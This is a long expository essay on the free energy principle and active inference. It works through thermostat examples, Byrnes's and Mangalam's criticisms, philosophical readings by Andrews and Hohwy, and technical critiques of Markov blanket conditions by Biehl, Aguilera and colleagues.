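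Suppose it's 5 degrees Celsius outside, and a room at about 20 degrees cools by 1.5 degrees an hour with the heater off and warms by 2.5 degrees an hour with it on. One thermostat is set to 20 degrees and another to 22.

| Change | What the room does |
|---|---|
| Sticky switch: heater comes on at 19.5 and goes off at 20.5 | Swings between 19.5 and 20.5, taking about 64 minutes per cycle |
| Thermostats at 20 and 22, AND gate | Stays near 20 |
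| Thermostats at 20 and 22, OR gate | Stays near 22 |
| One thermostat at 20, heater starts at most once an hour | Swings between about 19.1 and 20 |

With the AND gate, the heater runs only when both thermostats signal for heat, which happens only below 20 degrees. With the OR gate, one signal is enough, so the heater runs whenever the room is below 22. Most people can work this out in their heads.

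Someone starting from the active inference description might give one thermostat a preference for temperatures around 20 and the other a preference for temperatures around 22. If both preferences are bell curves of the same width, a natural way to combine them is to multiply them, but this gives a bell curve centred on 21, which is wrong for both gates. Averaging the curves doesn't help either, because narrow curves then give two equal peaks and no way to choose between them. The answer depends on the gate, which isn't part of either preference.

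A modeller can put it in by writing down the room's law of motion, as for the marble in the bowl of syrup. The temperature drifts up when below the switching point and down when above it, with some noise from draughts and passing people. If the noise variance is one square degree per hour, the lowest surprisal with the AND gate is at 20 degrees, and 21 degrees has about 3 nats more. With the OR gate, the lowest surprisal is at 22 degrees, and 21 has about 5 nats more. These answers are right, but to write down the law of motion, the modeller already had to know the answer to the quiz, that the switching point is 20 for the AND gate and 22 for the OR gate.

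The sticky switch is harder to describe. At 20 degrees the room may be warming or cooling, depending on whether the heater is on, so the description needs the heater's state as well as the temperature. The room also spends about the same amount of time at every temperature between 19.5 and 20.5. Surprisal is therefore flat over that range, and its slope doesn't show that the temperature is rising and falling.

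Leventov replies that control theory, the engineering theory of feedback, may suit designed systems but is very incomplete for brains and trained neural networks. When Byrnes pressed him about the thermostat, he agreed that the active inference description was unhelpful there but denied that it was incorrect. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a person that is as easy to read as an AND gate's. An observer who couldn't see the heating's wiring could still record that the room stays near 20 degrees and call this a preference.

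That preference would predict the room's temperature on an ordinary day, but not what happens if someone turns the thermostat set at 20 up to 24. With the AND gate, the room would then settle near 22, which is now the lower setting. To predict this, the observer would need a model of the parts, whether described in terms of feedback or active inference. Byrnes makes the same argument about animals that learn from reward.

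### Forecasts and settings

Byrnes thinks calling a thermostat's setting a prediction also blurs an important distinction between explicit and implicit predictions. A weather-forecasting computer makes explicit predictions, because it produces a signal now that its designers have optimised to match a different signal later. A thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only implicitly. Byrnes thinks the human cortex can build explicit models and use them to plan, which a thermostat can't do. If we say that both the cortex and the thermostat make predictions, he says, the word loses practically all its meaning, and people are prone to forget what is special about the cortex.

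Leventov objects that Byrnes doesn't define the two terms. He suspects the distinction is about whether minds contain representations of the world, which philosophers have already written a great deal about. The objection isn't quite fair, since Byrnes does define explicit prediction, and his definition suggests a test that doesn't depend on settling that debate. Suppose a room's thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but someone leaves a window open and the room stays at 12 for a week. A good forecaster who had been predicting 20 would start to predict 12, while the thermostat would stay set to 20 and keep the heater running.

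Active inference modellers can capture the difference by letting the system revise some of its beliefs and not others. But they have to learn which beliefs are fixed by studying the thermostat or the animal, because they can't derive this from the free energy principle. In an animal, some of the fixed beliefs may come from evolution. Byrnes complains that writers on the principle sometimes fail to separate what evolution has built in from what an animal has learned in its lifetime. Leventov answers that good work on evolution under the principle began to appear only in 2022. In December 2024, Byrnes also objected that people can want things without expecting them.

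### Mangalam's case against the Bayesian brain

Madhur Mangalam, a movement scientist at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, goes further than Byrnes. In a 2025 preprint, *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, he and his colleagues call for the free energy principle's "immediate retirement as a scientific framework". They say the principle offers no mechanisms, repackages ordinary feedback control as active inference, and lets its supporters read any outcome as evidence for it. They also say it has produced no novel, testable predictions about the brain or behaviour that weren't fitted to the facts afterwards.

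The critics' charge about feedback control is fair for thermostats. Whether they are right that the free energy principle makes no predictions depends on what they mean by the principle. Friston already concedes the point for the principle alone. If they include the process theories, Stewart Shipp's prediction about branching axons is a counterexample, because he made it before the evidence was in.

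In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, Mangalam (2025) gives more detailed evidence against the hypothesis that the brain carries out or approximates Bayesian inference. He treats predictive coding, active inference and the free energy principle as versions of this hypothesis. He argues that it began as a metaphor and that its supporters now defend it as a mechanism without having found one. He says they claim that neurons encode priors and prediction errors when the neural evidence looks good, but retreat to saying that the brain only behaves as if it were Bayesian when the evidence is unfavourable.

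He lists four ways in which researchers protect the hypothesis from bad results. They adjust the priors, blame imperfect inference, retreat to "as if" claims, or move to another level of analysis. In his clearest example, Kaliukhovich and Vogels recorded from single neurons in the macaque visual system and did not find the effects of repetition that predictive coding had led people to expect. Supporters suggested that the effects might occur at another scale, or only in certain tasks. That suggestion is legitimate if someone tests it, and one episode can't show how often researchers fail to do so.

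Mangalam also argues that many supposed successes have other explanations. When an odd sound interrupts a series of identical ones, the brain produces an electrical response called mismatch negativity. Supporters of predictive coding interpret it as a prediction error. But the neurons that respond to the repeated sound may have adapted, while those that respond to the odd one have not. Mangalam says models based on this simpler explanation reproduce similar responses. If so, the response on its own is weak evidence for predictive coding.

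Another of Mangalam's examples is a poor choice. He says that researchers typically infer the priors and likelihoods from the behaviour they want to explain, and cites a study of vision and touch by Ernst and Banks. But Ernst and Banks first measured how precisely people judged an object's height by sight alone and by touch alone, then used those measurements to predict judgements made with both. If the typical error is 1 millimetre by sight and 2 by touch, for example, people should give sight 80% of the weight, and their typical error with both should fall to 0.89 millimetres. That leaves an experimenter little room to adjust the prediction. Mangalam makes a stronger case when he says that people depart from this rule under time pressure or with unfamiliar stimuli, and that a match in behaviour doesn't show that neurons do the calculation.

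His biological evidence is also mixed. Brain activity has far more large fluctuations than a bell curve allows, which is a problem for the many models that assume bell curves, but less so for Bayesian inference in general, which works with distributions of any shape. He also argues that full Bayesian inference would use too much energy, since the brain is 2% of the body's mass and already uses about 20% of its energy. These figures show that energy is scarce, but they don't show how much energy the brain would need for approximate inference, which is what most supporters propose.

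Mangalam lists seven kinds of finding that would count against the hypothesis. They include persistent departures from Bayes' rule that noise and approximation can't explain, in tasks where the experimenter fixes the priors and likelihoods, and neural responses that stay the same when something violates an expectation. The list is useful, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable. His use of known biases, such as people's neglect of base rates, as evidence against the hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with that claim. His criticism is stronger when applied to researchers, who could test these hypotheses but too often explain away contrary results. He accepts that Bayesian models can be useful for describing behaviour, and that some tightly constrained ones may have better support.

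Friston and his collaborators do not seem to have published a reply to either paper by October 2026. Mangalam answers twelve common defences and includes a dialogue about whether a candle flame minimises free energy, but he invented the Bayesian theorist in it. White (2026), in *Beyond Bayes*, a blog post about Mangalam's paper, suggests "perhaps a compromise (or cop-out)", in which scientists use Bayesian models for prediction and dynamical models for causes. Mangalam already accepts something close to this.

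*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) had already rejected an accusation related to the "as if" charge, that users of the principle mistake a map for the territory. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff takes a middle position. In his *Response to Karl Friston*, he says that explaining the brain through generative models requires idealising it, and discusses Friston's comparison with the physicist's joke about a spherical cow. An idealisation can be a respectable part of an explanation, but physicists know roughly when the details they leave out start to matter. Mangalam challenges Bayesian modellers to specify this for the brain.

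### A tautology as a definition

In the discussion after Byrnes's post, Jeff Beck agreed that the free energy principle is a tautology but defended it. He argued that definitions are tautologies too, and that the research aims to define an agent precisely, in terms that fit known physics.

Beck compared this with the history of set theory. Mathematicians once assumed that any property defines a set. Bertrand Russell then considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Mathematicians found the contradiction only because they tried to state their assumptions exactly. Beck thinks our everyday idea of a belief might hide a similar problem, and that we won't know until somebody defines how a piece of matter can have one.

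He proposes to define a type of agent by how often each combination of sensation and action occurs at its boundary. An agent that stays the same type then keeps close to those frequencies by definition. He admits that the principle doesn't quite support this yet, for technical reasons.

The proposal also has a simpler problem. A woodlouse might spend most of its time moving slowly in the dark if it lives in a shady garden, but moving fast in the light if it lives on a sunny patio. Its boundary statistics would be quite different in the two places, so it would count as a different type of agent in each, even though it follows the same rule of slowing down in the dark. Defining the type by how the animal acts given what it senses would avoid this.

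Byrnes replied that definitions and algorithms are different subjects. Someone who fully understood a robot's algorithm could predict what the robot would do without deciding whether it was an agent. He said he would be interested in a definition that counted people as agents and excluded rocks and flames, but would then try to restate it without the free energy principle. Beck is right that a tautology can be useful, but to show that this one is, he would need the kind of definition Byrnes described. The principle alone doesn't provide one, since some of its defenders also apply the principle to rocks.

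Evolutionary biology had a similar problem with "survival of the fittest", as *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) recounts in discussing why some words take longer to read than others. If fitness only means reproductive success, the slogan reduces to saying that those who reproduce most reproduce most. Biologists can avoid this by tying fitness to traits they can observe separately, such as a moth's colour against the bark it rests on. The paper recommends that reading researchers likewise base their model of a reader on things like working memory, and not on the reading times they want to predict.

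Beck's definition could be used to predict behaviour. Suppose a biologist finds that woodlice in a garden move slowly 90% of the time in the dark and 20% of the time in the light. She then puts them on a patio where they spend 30% of their time in the dark. If they are still the same type of agent, they should move slowly 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the time. If they move slowly 80% of the time instead, they no longer count as the same type of agent, but the result doesn't refute the definition.

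## A third view: a modelling framework or a philosophical first principle

Some philosophers accept that the free energy principle makes no predictions, but they don't count this against it. They disagree about what the principle is for. Mel Andrews treats it as mathematics from which scientists can build models, while Jakob Hohwy treats it as an analysis of what it takes for a self-maintaining system to exist.

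### Structure and construal

Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, argues that it is a mistake to ask whether the principle is true, because the question treats a mathematical structure as an empirical theory. On this view, critics who complain that the principle lacks evidence and supporters who claim to have found some are both making this mistake.

Andrews relies on the philosopher Michael Weisberg's account of scientific models. A model has a structure, such as a set of equations, and a construal, which is the scientist's interpretation of what the equations are about. Andrews's example is the Lotka–Volterra model:

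dx/dt = ax − bxy and dy/dt = cxy − my

Alfred Lotka proposed equations of this kind in 1910 for chemical reactions that speed themselves up, with x and y as concentrations. In 1926 Vito Volterra applied them to fish, with x as the number of prey and y as the number of predators. Umberto d'Ancona had noticed that when fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped during the First World War, predators became more common and their prey rarer.

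The equations explain why. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, but over a full cycle the prey average m/c and the predators a/b. Fishing lowers a, the growth rate of the prey, and raises m, the death rate of the predators. Suppose a is 1 per year and m is 0.5 without fishing, and fishing changes them to 0.8 and 0.7. When the fishing stops, the average number of predators rises by 25% and the average number of prey falls by 29%. If d'Ancona had found more of both, that would have been evidence against Volterra's model of the fish, but chemists could still have used the same equations.

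Andrews wants to reserve the name "free energy principle" for the structure. Researchers have interpreted this structure as describing the cortex, embryos and whole societies. The resulting models disagree about whether the mind has internal representations, and some are dualist while others are materialist. If the free energy principle included all of these models, it would contradict itself, so Andrews prefers to call the principle empty and judge each model separately. Nobody can therefore use the principle to settle whether minds are physical or whether they contain representations.

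The comparison with Volterra's fish makes the free energy principle look more predictive than it is. Once Volterra had said what x and y stood for, his equations implied that predators and prey would respond to fishing in opposite ways, whatever the exact values of the constants. A biologist can say that the internal states are a bacterium's proteins and the external states are the sugar around it, but the principle doesn't imply which way the bacterium will swim until the biologist also supplies a generative model.

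A closer comparison, which Andrews also makes, is with the principle of maximum entropy. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes reinterpreted the mathematics of heat and pressure as a rule for reasoning with incomplete information. The rule is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what you know, so that you assume as little else as possible.

For example, if all you know about a loaded die is that its rolls average 4.5, the rule gives a six a probability of 0.35 and a one a probability of 0.05. If the die landed only on fours and fives, the prediction would be badly wrong, but this wouldn't refute Jaynes's rule. You would add what you had learned about the die and apply the rule again. Scientists in many fields find the rule useful even though it contains no information about dice or anything else.

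Andrews thinks the history of the mathematics explains much of the confusion. When the physicist Richard Feynman minimised free energy to approximate the behaviour of physical systems, it was a physical quantity. Computer scientists later borrowed the method for statistics and kept the name, although the quantity there isn't physical. They also use "temperature" for a non-physical quantity that a programmer can raise during a search for a good solution. Andrews uses the term "reification" for mistaking a feature of a model for a feature of the world.

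### Judging a structure that can't be false

Andrews recommends treating the free energy principle the way people treated Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. They played with it without asking for empirical support. This is a reasonable way to start, but researchers have limited time and need a way to tell good structures from bad ones. Andrews offers little guidance on this, apart from endorsing Colin Klein's suggestion that the principle is a starting point whose success depends on how well the detailed models built from it fit the evidence.

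In The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay asked three other researchers how they would choose in advance between two untestable theories. Cian O'Donnell thought some would prevail over time by helping people think of revealing experiments. David Barack, a philosopher, didn't mind an untestable theory if it was joined to a part that made testable predictions. Stephanie Palmer wanted researchers to work out what a framework implies for a particular part of the brain, then compare this with what other frameworks imply.

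Palmer had learned this from experience. She and her colleagues had calculated the most information that cells in the retina could carry about what the eye would see next, and found that real cells came close to that limit. Reviewers were hostile. She then checked whether a standard model of these cells, given the same images, would also reach the limit. It didn't, and she found the work much easier to publish. She thought researchers had made fewer such comparisons for the free energy principle.

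Palmer's approach suggests a better criterion than Klein's. A framework is worth using if it leads people to better models than they would have built without it. One active inference model predicted that the rats in the maze would go left 77% of the time. Confirming this would support the framework only if a simpler model of learning from reward didn't also predict 77%.

### Hohwy's comparison with natural selection

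The philosopher Hohwy started from a more ambitious view. In *A preposterous principle?*, part of a 2015 essay, he asked whether it is absurd to explain everything the brain does with one principle. He answered that the theory of evolution is just as ambitious and is true. He argued that if biologists found that evolution couldn't explain the eight eyes of most spiders, most people would start to doubt it everywhere else. He thought the free energy principle must likewise apply everywhere or be false.

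His reason involves what statisticians call explaining away. Suppose there is a 1% chance on a given night that a heat wave blacks out your neighbourhood, and an independent 1% chance that a possum tears down the power line to your house. If your lights go out, each explanation has a probability of about 50%. If you then see that the whole neighbourhood is dark, the probability of the possum drops back to 1%. Hohwy thinks it would likewise be too much of a coincidence for two explanations to account for an organism's ability to sustain itself.

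But the possum and the heat wave are rival explanations because either could have caused the blackout without the other. The free energy principle doesn't compete with a mechanism in this way. Calling shade the woodlice's low-surprisal state only redescribes the result of their slowing down in the dark, so it's no coincidence that both accounts are true.

Hohwy's argument works better for the narrower claim that the whole brain runs on predictions and prediction errors. He allows that some areas below the cortex may have evolved independently of this, and says we would need evidence to decide. The theory of evolution also isn't quite as all-or-nothing as he suggests. Biologists accept that many genetic differences spread by chance without doubting that natural selection shaped the eye.

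Biologists gather evidence for natural selection by measuring traits, survival and inheritance separately, which also keeps "survival of the fittest" from being a tautology. Peter and Rosemary Grant and their colleagues measured finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major before and after a drought in 1977, when small seeds ran out and mostly large, hard ones remained. Birds with deeper beaks were more likely to survive. The researchers also compared parents with offspring to estimate how much of the variation in beak depth was inherited.

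A biologist can use measurements like these to predict the beak depth of the next generation. If the survivors' beaks average 0.5 millimetres deeper than the original population's, and offspring inherit 80% of that difference, the next generation's beaks should average 0.4 millimetres deeper than the original population's. The Grants' team did find deeper beaks in the next generation, whereas chance alone would have been just as likely to make them shallower.

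The counterpart for the free energy principle would be to work out an organism's generative model from one kind of evidence, then use it to predict something else. Researchers can do this for particular models. Psychologists have shown that people tend to assume light comes from above, for example, and can use this to predict whether someone will see an ambiguous patch of shading as a bump or a dent. The bare principle adds nothing to a scientist's measurements that would make such a prediction possible. Hohwy conceded that the principle had far less evidence than evolution. The evidence also differs in kind, because findings about shading support a model of vision without changing the support for the bare principle.

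By 2021 Hohwy was presenting the principle as an analysis of what it means for a self-organising system to exist. This fits an unfalsifiable principle better than the comparison with evolution does, because nobody tests a conceptual analysis by experiment. In *Incorporating (variational) free energy models into mechanisms*, the philosopher Michał Piekarski quotes Hohwy as calling it a "regulatory principle" that guides people in constructing process theories.

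Hohwy hopes that this analysis will explain how a system can learn without a teacher. The listener at the hedge could learn this way because she could compute her free energy without anyone telling her whether the animal was a fox or a cat. This would be a real contribution to a theory of minds, although we would still need process theories to explain how brains do it. Hohwy accepts that the principle doesn't imply any particular cognitive architecture.

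It's less clear that the bare principle makes this contribution. The listener had something to learn because her belief differed from the correct posterior, and the bare principle has no such gap. Some self-maintaining systems also don't need to learn, such as the organism Byrnes imagined in a perfectly uniform environment. So the listener illustrates one way of learning without a teacher, but this doesn't follow from an analysis of existence.

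Sánchez-Cañizares (2021), in *The Free Energy Principle*, defends the principle as a heuristic for unifying the life sciences, but rejects the philosophical reading that Friston and his colleagues call Markovian monism. On that reading, an internal state can be described both by its own probability and by the belief about the outside world that it stands for. This double description is meant to explain how a physical thing can know about its surroundings. Sánchez-Cañizares objects that the argument is circular, because it starts by dividing the system from its environment and concludes with a duality it had already assumed.

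He thinks this is harmless in science, where researchers can start from assumptions they haven't justified, but not in a philosophy meant to reach ultimate foundations. The same problem limits Hohwy's analysis, which can't explain why there are any self-maintaining things because it assumes they exist.

### Who has the generative model?

Researchers who use the principle often write that an organism has a generative model of its environment. van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues that these models are better understood as tools that scientists use. On this instrumentalist view, a model can help us understand an organism without being something the organism has.

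In dry regions, for example, a tree's rings tend to be wide in wet years and narrow in dry ones, so a climate scientist can use them to work out past rainfall without supposing that the tree works out anything.

In Andrews's reconstruction, van Es starts from the claim that scientific models represent things, or at least depend on scientists' social practices. An organism's internal states only vary with its surroundings, and the organism has no such practices to give those states meaning, so it doesn't have a model.

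Andrews agrees with the conclusion but not the argument. Many philosophers deny that scientific models must represent anything. And a generative model is just a joint probability distribution, so there was no reason to expect it to be a model in the scientist's sense.

The second objection is right, but it makes the claim that organisms have generative models much less interesting. Tree rings and rainfall have a joint probability distribution too. Someone who thinks that brains have generative models in a way that trees don't needs further evidence, and successful modelling of behaviour may not provide it. The complete class theorem in statistics implies that, under certain conditions, any reasonable way of making decisions is optimal for some prior. So finding a model on which an animal's behaviour is optimal doesn't show that the animal has that model in its head.

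### Maps and territories

Critics accuse Friston and his colleagues of confusing the map with the territory by mistaking features of their models for features of organisms. Gomez-Marin sums up the complaint as "Life can't live in a map." In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (revised June 2025), Ramstead and colleagues reply that there are two maps and that the mathematics distinguishes between them.

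One is the scientist's generative model, which covers both the organism and its surroundings and doesn't have to be inside the organism. The other is the recognition model, the distribution over external states that the organism's internal states stand for. So the scientist has a map of something that itself behaves like a map. Ramstead and colleagues say they need only describe the organism "as if" it performs inference, without assuming that it literally does. They accept that people can still commit the fallacy by mistaking their own model for the process that produces the behaviour.

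This is a good answer to the charge that the mathematics itself is confused, but it uses a very weak standard for what counts as a map. Ramstead and colleagues hold that anything that estimates the statistics of something else thereby represents it. They also hold that being coupled to the other thing is enough, which would mean that the tree represents the rainfall.

The bare principle equates an organism's belief with the correct posterior, so an organism that fitted it exactly could lack information but could never misread the information it had. To describe someone who hears clear evidence of a fox but concludes it was a cat, a modeller has to let the belief differ from the correct posterior, then find out from experiments how it differs.

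Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the distinction between map and territory is less sharp than critics assume. They show that minimising free energy is mathematically equivalent to maximising entropy under constraints, as in Jaynes's rule. They conclude that a free energy model is the best possible model of a system, given what we know, and that this limits what any model of a physical process can be.

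The loaded die shows how much the answer depends on what we know. A probability of 0.35 for a six was the best answer for someone who knew only the average, but the true probability was zero. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend mostly on the choice of generative model. Their proof also assumes that a thing models its environment optimally, so we can't use it to show that a bacterium or a brain does this.

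If we accept their account, we can use the same terms to describe how the internal states of bacteria and people track the outside world. We would still need another theory to explain what people have that trees lack, such as the ability to think about a fox when none is nearby.

### Piekarski's mechanisms

Piekarski wants to connect the free energy principle to the brain's working parts. He starts from the philosopher William Bechtel's account of biological mechanisms, which need both a supply of energy and constraints that direct it. In a car engine, for example, burning petrol moves the piston only because the cylinder walls stop the hot gas from escaping in other directions. In organisms, some mechanisms also control others, as a switch controls a machine.

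Piekarski proposes that variational free energy is a constraint of this sort on the mechanisms described by predictive processing, the family of theories that includes predictive coding. On his view, which he calls moderate realism, a brain behaves as if it minimised free energy because it contains a mechanism that does something close to that. An instrumentalist can accept that the brain behaves this way without believing anything about how it works.

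He doesn't claim that every part of the mathematics corresponds to something in the brain. He follows Michael Kirchhoff and two colleagues, who warn against a "literalist fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a model must be merely an instrument because it isn't literally true in every detail. A model can contain useful fictions and still be approximately true of a real mechanism.

One obstacle is that Bechtel means free energy in the physical sense, which he explicitly distinguishes from Friston's. Friston has argued that the two coincide, but Piekarski rejects the argument because he thinks it treats both as constructs of the scientist. Piekarski relies instead on evidence that processing information uses energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹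 joules at body temperature.

This minimum is too small to be much use in explaining how the brain works. At that energy per erasure, a brain running on 20 watts could make nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Real neurons use far more energy per bit, so brains benefit from being efficient. But a brain would need energy to compute whether or not it minimised variational free energy. Piekarski's evidence is a good reason to include energy in models of the brain, but it gives little support to variational free energy in particular.

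He also describes variational free energy as a fictional entity that helps people understand the real system. A fiction can't direct the flow of energy through a neuron, so presumably the connections between neurons do this, and variational free energy describes the result. Piekarski comes close to saying this when he accepts that the principle alone doesn't commit anyone to a view about what exists, and that people take on such a commitment only when they apply the principle through a process theory. His realism is then about predictive processing, which neuroscientists can test.

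His most practical suggestion is that predictive processing models should include energy use. Two different brain circuits could both make the listener at the hedge 80% confident that the animal is a fox. One passes on the whole sound at every moment, while the other passes on only the differences from what it predicted. The listener's answers wouldn't reveal which circuit she has. But during a long stretch of predictable noise, the second circuit should send fewer signals, and it should use less energy overall if making the predictions takes less energy than it saves. Measuring energy use could therefore help explain how people hear, but a biologist studying how a bacterium finds sugar would have to look for a different mechanism, because a bacterium has no such circuit.

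## Whether brains and organisms meet the principle's conditions

Millidge suggests judging the free energy principle by its applicability, as well as its simplicity and fruitfulness. He asks whether brains obey a Langevin equation with the right kind of noise, have a steady state, and have a Markov blanket. He thinks that if brains fail any of these conditions, much of the literature applying the principle to them would effectively be falsified, even though the mathematics would still hold.

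### Growing, learning and dying

In a Langevin equation, a system's rate of change depends only on its present state, plus noise. A rat's behaviour depends on what happened to it yesterday, but a modeller can usually account for this by adding variables that hold traces of the past, such as the strengths of the rat's synapses, to the present state.

The usual derivation also assumes white noise, which is uncorrelated from one moment to the next. Da Costa thinks that any biological system described above the level of molecules will plausibly have noise that is correlated over time, as gusts of wind are for a bird. Adding variables often helps here too, because one can treat the gusts as the output of another process that has its own white noise. The Langevin condition therefore rarely rules a system out, but each added variable also has to fit the steady state and the Markov blanket.

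The steady state is harder to find in an animal, because animals grow and age. Death is the only condition an animal stays in forever, so over a long enough period its lowest-surprisal states are the ones it has when dead. Friston and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the probability distribution of its states to stay the same only over the timescale of interest.

This works well for anything that settles quickly, but badly for learning. If a mouse's temperature recovers from a disturbance within an hour, it can run through its usual range many times in a week, while the mouse barely ages. But a mouse that learns the way to some food in one afternoon may remember it for life. Its synapses don't keep running through the same range of states, as its temperature does, so there may be no timescale long enough for them to settle and short enough for the mouse to stay the same.

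Millidge accepts that meeting the principle's conditions approximately might be good enough. Physicists can treat a planet as if all its mass were at one point, with little loss of accuracy in their predictions. He says nobody knows whether the free energy principle is similarly robust, or whether the slightest departure from its conditions invalidates the main results.

### A missing connection is not a Markov blanket

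In Friston's 2013 version of the argument, the inside and outside of a system influence each other only through sensory and active states, which form its boundary. A Markov blanket instead requires the inside and outside to be statistically independent given the present boundary states. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither condition implies the other.

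One of their counterexamples has an external variable e, a sensory variable s, an active variable a and an internal variable i:

de/dt = −e − ⅔s − ⅔a

ds/dt = −s − ⅔e − ⅔a

da/dt = −a − ⅔s − ⅔i

di/dt = −i − ⅔s − ⅔a

Each equation also has independent noise of equal strength. Neither the external variable e nor the internal variable i appears in the other's equation. Even so, e and i have a correlation of 0.15 across moments that share the same value of s and the same value of a.

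This happens because earlier values of the boundary states s and a affected both e and i, which still carry traces of them. Similarly, if two people on the same street keep weather diaries, knowing today's weather doesn't make the diaries independent, because both also record yesterday's.

A correlation of 0.15 is small, so someone who already knew s and a could use i to explain only about 2% of the remaining variation in e. The table shows what happens if all the influences of ⅔ become weaker. The last column gives the number of independent measurements an experimenter would need for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% threshold.

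| Strength of each influence | Correlation left between inside and outside | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.15 | 340 |
| 0.33 | 0.047 | 3,500 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 350,000 |

A defender could reasonably say that a weakly coupled system has a Markov blanket for practical purposes, but Biehl and colleagues found that later steps of the argument can fail even in systems with a perfect blanket.

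The argument has to express the motion of the internal and active states in terms of their own surprisal slopes. This isn't generally possible unless certain circulating flows across the boundary are absent. One later version assumed that they were. Biehl and colleagues showed that, under this assumption, sensory states can't directly affect internal states, and active states can't directly affect external states. In an animal built like this, light falling on the eye would have to move a muscle before it could affect the brain.

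Biehl and colleagues also objected to the step from motion to belief. In the 2013 version, the belief that the internal state stands for is supposed to equal the correct posterior, but they showed that the gap between the two can be as large as you like. Later versions instead use the most likely internal state for each boundary state. This avoids the counterexamples, but anyone who knows the boundary state can then work out the belief without observing the internal state, so it's unclear in what sense the internal state holds that belief.

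These problems don't affect active inference models, which assume free energy minimisation from the start. Biehl and colleagues also left open whether Friston could repair his argument.

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied that some criticisms were correct but none undermined the principle. They said it applies only to systems that have both the sparse connections and the Markov blanket, and admitted that early papers hadn't made this explicit. This reply makes the principle narrower and easier to test. A biologist might have thought that finding a cell membrane was enough under the 2013 version, but must now also show that the inside and the outside are conditionally independent.

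On beliefs, Friston and colleagues replied that the size of the gap doesn't matter if it is the same everywhere, because adding a constant doesn't change the slope of free energy. They conceded that nothing guarantees a constant gap. Even a constant gap would weaken the claim about inference, since the system's internal states could change just as a good reasoner's would while representing a badly mistaken belief.

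### How few simple systems qualify

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often systems meet the principle's conditions. They studied linear equations whose variables influence each other weakly, because these describe the simplest systems that have the properties the principle requires and can be out of equilibrium, as living things are.

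For such systems they derived a formula for the dependence that remains between inside and outside. With equal noise throughout, the correlation left between an internal and an external variable is approximately

¼ × the sum, over boundary variables, of (influence on the outside × influence on the inside)

Two boundary variables with influences of 0.1 give ¼ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.005, as in the table. For an exact Markov blanket, the products must cancel or each be zero. They are all zero in a one-way loop, where the outside affects the senses, the senses affect the inside, the inside affects the actions and the actions affect the outside. A lizard isn't this kind of loop, because its muscles both move it across the ground and warm its blood. Even a one-way loop generally has no exact Markov blanket when the influences are strong.

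The requirement about circulating flows is harder to meet. In its strict form, it requires the influences between the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside to be symmetric. For example, if the sun warms a lizard's skin, the skin would have to warm the sun just as strongly. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the principle's conditions hold only for "a very narrow space of parameters", and that living things don't generally have this symmetry.

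Narrow conditions are a weak objection on their own, since Pythagoras' theorem holds exactly for very few triangles but is still useful for those that come close. It matters more how far a typical system is from meeting the conditions. With influences of 0.1, the blanket condition fails by only 0.005. But a one-way influence of 0.1 from the actions to the outside produces a circulating flow with a coefficient of 0.05, ten times as large. Weakly coupled systems therefore come much closer to having a Markov blanket than to meeting the requirement about circulation.

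Friston, Da Costa and Parr allow some circulation between the outside and the senses, and between the inside and the actions. They give the eardrum, which vibrates with the air, as an example of the first kind, and the brain circuits that produce breathing as an example of the second. In this version, the sun can warm the lizard without being warmed in return. Aguilera and colleagues say it isn't clear how to connect this version with free energy minimisation, and that it runs into similar problems.

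### What the averages track

The derivation also has to connect free energy with what a system does over time. Aguilera and colleagues found that it does this by treating two different averages as the same. Suppose an outside variable y and a boundary variable b follow

dy/dt = −y + 2b and db/dt = −b − y

with equal noise added to each. Without the noise, both would spiral in to zero. With it, the best guess about y is always 0.2 times b, so when b is 1 the best guess is 0.2.

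When b is 1, y rises at an average rate of −0.2 + 2 = 1.8. But b falls at an average rate of 1.2 at those moments, so the best guess about y falls at 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. The strict form of the derivation treats these two rates as approximately equal, although here they have opposite signs.

The strict version requires symmetric influences, which make the average flow zero to a first approximation, so the flow does not show where the best guess is going. In weakly coupled systems, Aguilera and colleagues found that the average flow matches the rate of change of the best guess only if there is no noise and the animal observes its surroundings without affecting them. In their simulations, a quantity that followed the average flow drifted randomly even when the noise was very weak, while the real best guess did not.

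Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already said that the inference appears only on average. They compared this with brain-wave research, in which experimenters play the same sound many times and average the responses. The comparison doesn't quite fit. Those experimenters align their recordings to the moment of the sound, so the average still shows how the response develops, whereas the average flow pools every moment at which the boundary is in the same state, whatever happened before.

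Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but said that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted how surprisal and free energy are related, especially their slopes and minima. If the principle is only about averages, a single recording of one animal can't count against it, and we can't use the principle to predict much about what that animal will do next. Aguilera and colleagues compare the principle to the idea that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which doesn't specify what any one organism does.

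### Larger systems

Aguilera's equations describe a handful of variables, whereas a brain has billions. Ramstead and colleagues reply that the negative results concern small systems, and that Markov blankets are everywhere in large systems with sparse connections. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), a comment on Aguilera's paper, is more cautious. It accepts that missing connections produce a blanket only in certain cases, but describes one as likely in large, sparse systems. Da Costa calls the general claim the sparse coupling conjecture and says researchers have only partially demonstrated it.

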